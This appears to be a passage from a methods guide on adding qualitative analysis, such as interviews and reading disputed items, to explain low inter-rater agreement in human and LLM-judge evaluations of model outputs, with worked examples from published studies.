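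Scored examples in the prompt can help an automatic judge use the scale more as people do. In tests with three raters and 100 items, Calderon and colleagues found that adding four scored examples raised GPT-4o mini's correlation with people on SummEval from 0.49 to 0.60. The share of raters it beat rose from zero to an average of 77%. They attribute the improvement to the judge's scores being distributed more like the human scores.

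Trying several prompts gives an inadequate judge more chances to pass by luck. In the study by Omar and colleagues, letting each judge use the best of up to five prompting methods raised the number of passes from 71 to 95. Some of the extra passes probably reflect better prompts, but each inadequate prompt has up to a 5% chance of passing. With five independent tries, the chance that at least one passes could reach 23%. A small team can avoid this by choosing the prompt on one set of rated outputs and testing it once on another, even if that means asking its three raters for 50 more scores each.

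## When to add qualitative analysis

The right response to a low alpha depends on why the raters disagreed. A team might rewrite a vague question, replace a careless rater, recruit specialists if the raters' expertise was unequal, or report two opinions side by side if the raters really held different views. The ratings can contain signs of each of these common causes, but they are seldom enough to identify the cause, so somebody has to read the outputs or talk to the raters to confirm it.

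| Cause | Trace in the ratings | What would confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Vague question | The same raters agree well on other criteria | They explain the criterion differently |
| Careless rating | A rater's scores change when they rate the same outputs again | They can't find a reason for their first score |
| Different expertise | The gaps cluster on one topic | One rater points out an error, and the other accepts it |
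| Different views | The gap is steady and survives a second round | Each understands the other's reasons and keeps their own score |

The steady patterns that Amidei and colleagues found behind low agreement make carelessness unlikely, but they fit any of the other three causes.

*How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) reports a case in which one rater scored consistently higher than the other three. The four raters scored models' behaviour on 449 days of conversation. On the main outcome, one rater averaged 2.47 and the others 2.09 to 2.21. Weighted kappa was 0.91 to 0.95 among those three but only about 0.69 between them and the fourth. The researchers used the median of the four scores, which one high rater barely affects. This was sensible for their purpose, but a median would also barely reflect the scores of a rater who had noticed something the others missed.

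Vague questions are easier to detect when a study compares several ways of asking. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) measured how well experts agreed under four schemes for rating empathy, and mean weighted kappa ranged from 0.41 to 0.60. In the scheme with the lowest kappa, the other components predicted more than 90% of the variance in each component, so the experts were barely distinguishing between them. The paper attributes this to unclear definitions. A small team could find the same problem by asking two raters to explain each component in their own words.

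### Ratings first, then the items that split the panel

Methodologists call this an explanatory sequential design, because the qualitative part explains some of the quantitative results, according to the *Practical Guide to Achieve Rigor and Data Integration in Mixed Methods Research*. For a small panel it could go like this:

1. Collect independent ratings and compute each rater's mean, alpha and the pairwise rhos.
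2. Pick items to read by a rule chosen in advance, such as the ten with the widest gaps and ten others at random.
3. Ask each rater separately to explain their scores, before they see anyone else's.
4. Sort the explanations by cause.
5. Fix what needs fixing, and have the panel score new items.

The random items are there for comparison. Finding that most of the outputs raters disagreed on are long doesn't explain the disagreement if most of the other outputs are long too. The panel needs new items at the end because raters remember the ones they discussed.

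In the six-output table, A scored 2, 3, 4, 4, 5 and 5, and C scored 1, 2, 3, 3, 4 and 4. Carelessness is not a plausible explanation. If C were equally likely to land a point below A, level with A or a point above, the chance of landing below six times running would be one in 729. A researcher could ask:

- **Both:** What does a 3 mean to you? What were you comparing the outputs with: each other, a professional's work, or what you expect from a model?
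- **A, who never gave a 1:** What would a 1 look like, and why was output 1 better than that?
- **C, who never gave a 5:** What would output 6 have needed to get one? Is anything missing from all six?

The answers lead to different repairs.

| What A and C reveal | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| A gives a 5 to anything usable, and C only to flawless work | Vague question | Define the top score |
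| C takes a point off every output because none cites a source | Vague question | Decide whether sources count, and put it in the rubric |
| C found factual errors that A missed | Different expertise | Check the errors, and add raters who can spot them |
| They agree on the definitions and the facts, and C still thinks the outputs are worse | Different views | Report both means |

Whatever the answers, the explanation still has to be tested on the next batch. If redefining the top score is the right fix, most of the one-point gap should disappear on outputs that neither rater has seen. If it doesn't, the explanation was wrong or incomplete, however convincing it sounded.

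### Three psychiatrists and one criterion

*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) used this design with three psychiatrists. After a 90-minute calibration session, they rated 360 model responses to invented mental-health messages on eight factors, from 1 to 5. Each then gave a 45-to-60-minute interview. The methods section describes the ratings and interviews as a planned sequence, but the discussion calls the interviews post hoc, and the paper mentions no preregistration.

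Agreement was poor on every factor, with single-rater ICCs from 0.087 to 0.295. The lowest was for "boundaries and ethical disclaimers", which also had an alpha of −0.20. On that factor, Expert A's scores averaged 3.82 and Expert C's averaged 2.13. C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 responses, including 163 of the 170 that A scored 4.

The interviews explained this quickly. C gave a high score only if the response told the user outright that it came from an AI and not a professional. A was satisfied if the response suggested professional help and didn't pose as therapy. Ninety minutes of calibration had not revealed this difference.

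The experts differed mostly in how high they scored overall. Jafari and colleagues instead read the negative alpha as a sign that when one expert scored a response high, the others scored it low. But alpha can be negative just because some raters consistently score higher than others. If each of three raters gave every response the same score, but the three scores differed, alpha would be about −0.5. The ICC for this factor is slightly positive, which is possible only if the experts' scores rose and fell together a little, on average.

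They also conclude that the conflict is about values and that no better rubric could remove it, but the rubric's wording gives reason to doubt this. A 2 means "No disclaimer; oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans", and a 4 means a clear statement of the model's role plus a recommendation of professional care when warranted. A response that recommends a doctor, stays within its role and never mentions being an AI fits neither. C relied on the missing disclaimer and A on the referral, and both had a basis in the rubric.

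Splitting the factor into two questions would show how much of the gap comes from the wording. The first would be whether the response states that it is an AI, which anyone can check, and the second would be whether this user needed to be told. The experts may well still disagree about the second question, and that disagreement would be a real difference of view.

If C's explanation is right, the 28 responses that C didn't rate 2, which averaged about 3.6, should be the ones with an explicit reminder. Jafari and colleagues have released the responses and ratings, so anyone can check this.

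### Reading the gaps between people and a judge

The same design works when one of the raters is a model. *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (Han, Shin and colleagues, 2026) used interviews of eight mathematics teachers, divided into 712 excerpts. Five models each wrote one sentence per excerpt on what the speaker was trying to express. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, scored all 3,560 sentences on measures such as faithfulness and correctness. Four trained people scored 60 of the sentences from 1 to 5 for accuracy, nuance and coherence, with three people per sentence.

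A single rater's scores had a reliability of 0.55 for accuracy and 0.49 for the other two criteria. Averaging three raters' scores raised these to 0.78 and 0.74, and Han and colleagues sensibly used the averages. Even these figures are probably a little high, because they come from the consistency form of the ICC although the four raters rotated.

The judge's and the people's rankings of the five models had a rho of 0.60 (p = 0.28). Both put Command R+ and Gemini 2.5 Pro in the bottom two, and Han and colleagues recommend using a judge to eliminate weak models. But two unrelated rankings of five models would share the same bottom two one time in ten. Reading the outputs also showed that Gemini often stopped mid-sentence, so its low rank may be due more to a technical fault than to how well it interprets teachers.

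Han and colleagues then read the sentences where the human and judge scores differed most, along with the judge's written explanations for its scores.

| What the speaker said | What the model wrote | People | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Right, right, oh my god, that's a lot" | The interviewer is astonished | 4.89 | 2.00 |
| A system "gave me a negative", then some support | Its unreliability was frustrating | 4.22 | 2.00 |
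| "Mmm, for math teacher. Yeah, okay" | The speaker describes long experience as an educator | 2.22 | 5.00 |
| "So we're talking about a PD that" | The interviewee discusses professional development | 2.44 | 5.00 |

The judge marked down inferences that went beyond the literal words, even when people thought the inferences were right, and gave full marks to sentences that stayed on topic but interpreted little. No correlation could have revealed this. A possible fix is to tell the judge that reasonable inferences from tone are allowed.

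However, Han and colleagues don't report how many of the 60 sentences fit each pattern, and the widest gaps may not be typical. The judge's faithfulness score reflects whether a response adds unsupported information, while the human score averages accuracy, nuance and coherence. A 2.00 for "astonished" is harsh but defensible as a faithfulness score, so some of these gaps come from the choice of measure and not from bad judging.

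### Interviews or comments first, then a scale

A team that doesn't yet know what to ask raters can start with open comments and build the scale from them, which is called an exploratory sequential design. *How to … do mixed‐methods research* gives an example from pharmacy, in which researchers interviewed 27 people about how hospital pharmacists prescribe, grouped the answers into themes, and turned the themes into questions for a survey of 274.

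The team could show 20 outputs to a few intended users or specialists and ask what is good and bad about each one, without offering a scale. It would then group the comments, write a criterion for each recurring concern, and describe each score with examples from the comments. Two people who took no part in the interviews would score a pilot batch using only the written rubric. If their alpha is low on a criterion, the team would revise its wording before the main study.

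Interviewing first might have helped the psychiatrists. Jafari and colleagues built their rubric from existing frameworks, and none of its eight factors covers cultural fit. Expert C called cultural context crucial in the interview, after all the ratings were finished. Nobody can tell which of the eight scores, if any, C's concern about culture affected. But a scale built from three people's interview comments would miss whatever all three overlooked.

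### Both at once, with a rule for conflicts

In a convergent design, the team collects ratings and comments over the same period, analyses them separately and then compares the results. The comparison is informative only if neither analysis influenced the other. The team should decide in advance what to do if the results conflict, since otherwise it can believe whichever one it prefers.

Moffatt, White and colleagues (2006), in *Using quantitative and qualitative data in health services research*, describe a conflict of this kind. They ran a trial of welfare advice for 126 people aged 60 or over and interviewed 25 of them. They compared the two sets of results only after completing both analyses. The health and social scales showed almost no effect, but the interviews suggested wide benefits, including less worry about money.

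The researchers considered six possible responses, such as checking the rigour of each part, comparing the two samples and asking whether both had measured the same outcome. This resolved some of the conflict. Many people had received the extra money for only about two months when the researchers measured their health, and the interviewees didn't expect money to cure their illnesses. But everyone interviewed viewed the advice positively, whatever they had gained from it. *The clinical and cost effectiveness of a Breathlessness Intervention Service* also found more positive results in interviews than in its quantitative data. People who test a chatbot may be just as positive when they talk to the team that built it.

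You can compare the quantitative and qualitative findings by listing the key ones and labelling each. *'It just wasn’t going to be heard’*, a study of meetings between people with diabetes and health professionals, uses four labels: convergence, complementarity, dissonance (the sources contradict each other) and silence (only one source mentions the point). It found four cases of dissonance. In questionnaires, for example, participants reported feeling comfortable expressing opinions in every meeting, but in interviews they described discomfort in the joint one, a contradiction that averaging the answers would have hidden.

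When ratings and comments conflict in a model evaluation, the team can use the ratings for claims about which system scored higher and the comments for claims about why. If the comments describe a serious fault that the ratings don't reflect, the panel rates the outputs again for that fault before the team publishes anything. *The Iterative Convergent Design for Mobile Health Usability Testing* similarly advises gathering more data or reanalysing when the quantitative and qualitative parts disagree.

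### Does the reading need its own agreement figure?

People who read comments usually sort them into categories, such as "unclear rubric" or "missed an error", and eventually count how many fall into each. Another reader might have sorted the comments differently, so reliability is a concern here too. Qualitative researchers disagree about how to address it.

McDonald, Schoenebeck and Forte (2019), in *Reliability and Inter-rater Reliability in Qualitative Research*, reviewed qualitative papers from two conferences on human–computer interaction and found that about one in nine reported a statistic for agreement between coders, the people who assign the categories. They think a statistic is appropriate when coders divide the material or apply categories fixed beforehand, and that the case for one is strong when the findings depend on frequency counts. They think it may be unnecessary when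 the coding is too obvious to need a second person or when the categories are only a step towards a theory.

Virginia Braun and Victoria Clarke, two psychologists who developed a widely used method, thematic analysis, object to treating agreement as a universal standard. Their paper *One size fits all?* distinguishes three versions of the method. "Coding reliability" versions use a codebook, several coders and an agreement statistic. "Codebook" versions use a structured set of codes but don't usually measure agreement. In their own "reflexive" version, a researcher develops themes through repeated interpretation, and the researcher's perspective is a resource for the analysis. They argue that a statistic designed to remove that perspective makes no sense in reflexive analysis.

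*H is for Human and How (Not) To Evaluate Qualitative Research* (2024) argues that measurement does nothing to establish the validity of a qualitative study. That is too strong for studies that report counts. If a study reports that eight of the 12 disagreements came from the rubric, readers need to know whether a second person would also have found eight. Matching labels from two coders would add little to an interpretation such as "the psychiatrists have different ideas of what a chatbot is for", and readers would learn more from the passages that fit it badly.

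Mixing the two approaches causes problems. Jafari and colleagues report a reflexive thematic analysis, but they coded the interviews with a list of categories, one of which contrasts "safety-first" with "empowerment-focused" raters. Braun and Clarke would call this confused, and a University of Auckland checklist for reviewers lists a codebook in a supposedly reflexive analysis as a warning sign. If the researchers wrote the list before reading the transcripts, finding a "safety-first" expert is also weaker evidence than if the idea had come from the interviews.

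The opposite mistake is to add a statistic for show. McDonald and Seberger (2026), in *Performing Rigor*, examined 919 publications that cite the 2019 guidelines and found interpretive aims alongside expectations of coding and agreement. They warn against "pseudo-quantitative coding practices" and want researchers to explain how they reached their interpretation. A dozen comments are too few for a stable alpha, so in a small evaluation it is usually enough for two people to sort the comments separately and for the paper to include both sortings.

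### When it is worth the time

Qualitative analysis is worth adding when knowing the cause of a disagreement would change what the team does next. The need is clearest when a criterion has a low alpha and the team intends to keep using it, because new scores will otherwise show the same disagreement. Qualitative analysis is also useful for rare, serious failures. The clinicians who compared counselling dialogues gave only 11 unsafe verdicts, and a team would learn more from reading those dialogues than from any coefficient. If one rater consistently scores higher than another, it is worth asking the raters a few questions when the study reports pass rates or average scores.

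Qualitative analysis is unnecessary when the conclusion would be the same whatever the explanation. Raters A and C order the six outputs identically, so a team that only wants the best two has no reason to interview them. It is also unnecessary for facts that anyone can check, such as whether a reply contains a link. Many product teams don't need a panel. hamel.dev's *How many people should annotate my LLM outputs?* (2025) advises most small and medium-sized companies to let one domain expert decide what counts as good, which avoids conflicts between annotators. That is reasonable for a company setting its own standard, but it doesn't show that other experts would agree. In *Beyond integration*, Krumsvik and Johansen (2026) describe it as opportunism to add methods merely because they are available.

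Qualitative analysis misleads when a team uses quotations to explain away a low alpha. Suppose alpha is 0.15, and the paper quotes three thoughtful comments and concludes that the disagreement reflects diverse perspectives. Articulate raters can supply such comments even if they scored carelessly, because people asked to justify a score will usually find a reason.

Interviews can seem to support a misreading of the scores, as they probably did in the psychiatrists' study. Jafari and colleagues conclude from Expert C's harm scores, the highest of the three at 4.73 for severity and 4.78 for likelihood, that C saw the most potential harm in the responses. They present this as part of C's coherent clinical outlook. But in their rubric a 5 on either scale means no harm, and a 1 for severity means that death or irreversible harm is likely, so C apparently saw the least harm.

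Some precautions make this less likely. The team can choose which items to read before seeing the comments, and report how many comments contradict its explanation as well as how many support it. Someone who hasn't seen the scores can sort the comments. Best of all, the team can use each rater's explanation to predict scores on a new batch of outputs, write the predictions down before collecting the scores, and publish the result even if the predictions are wrong.
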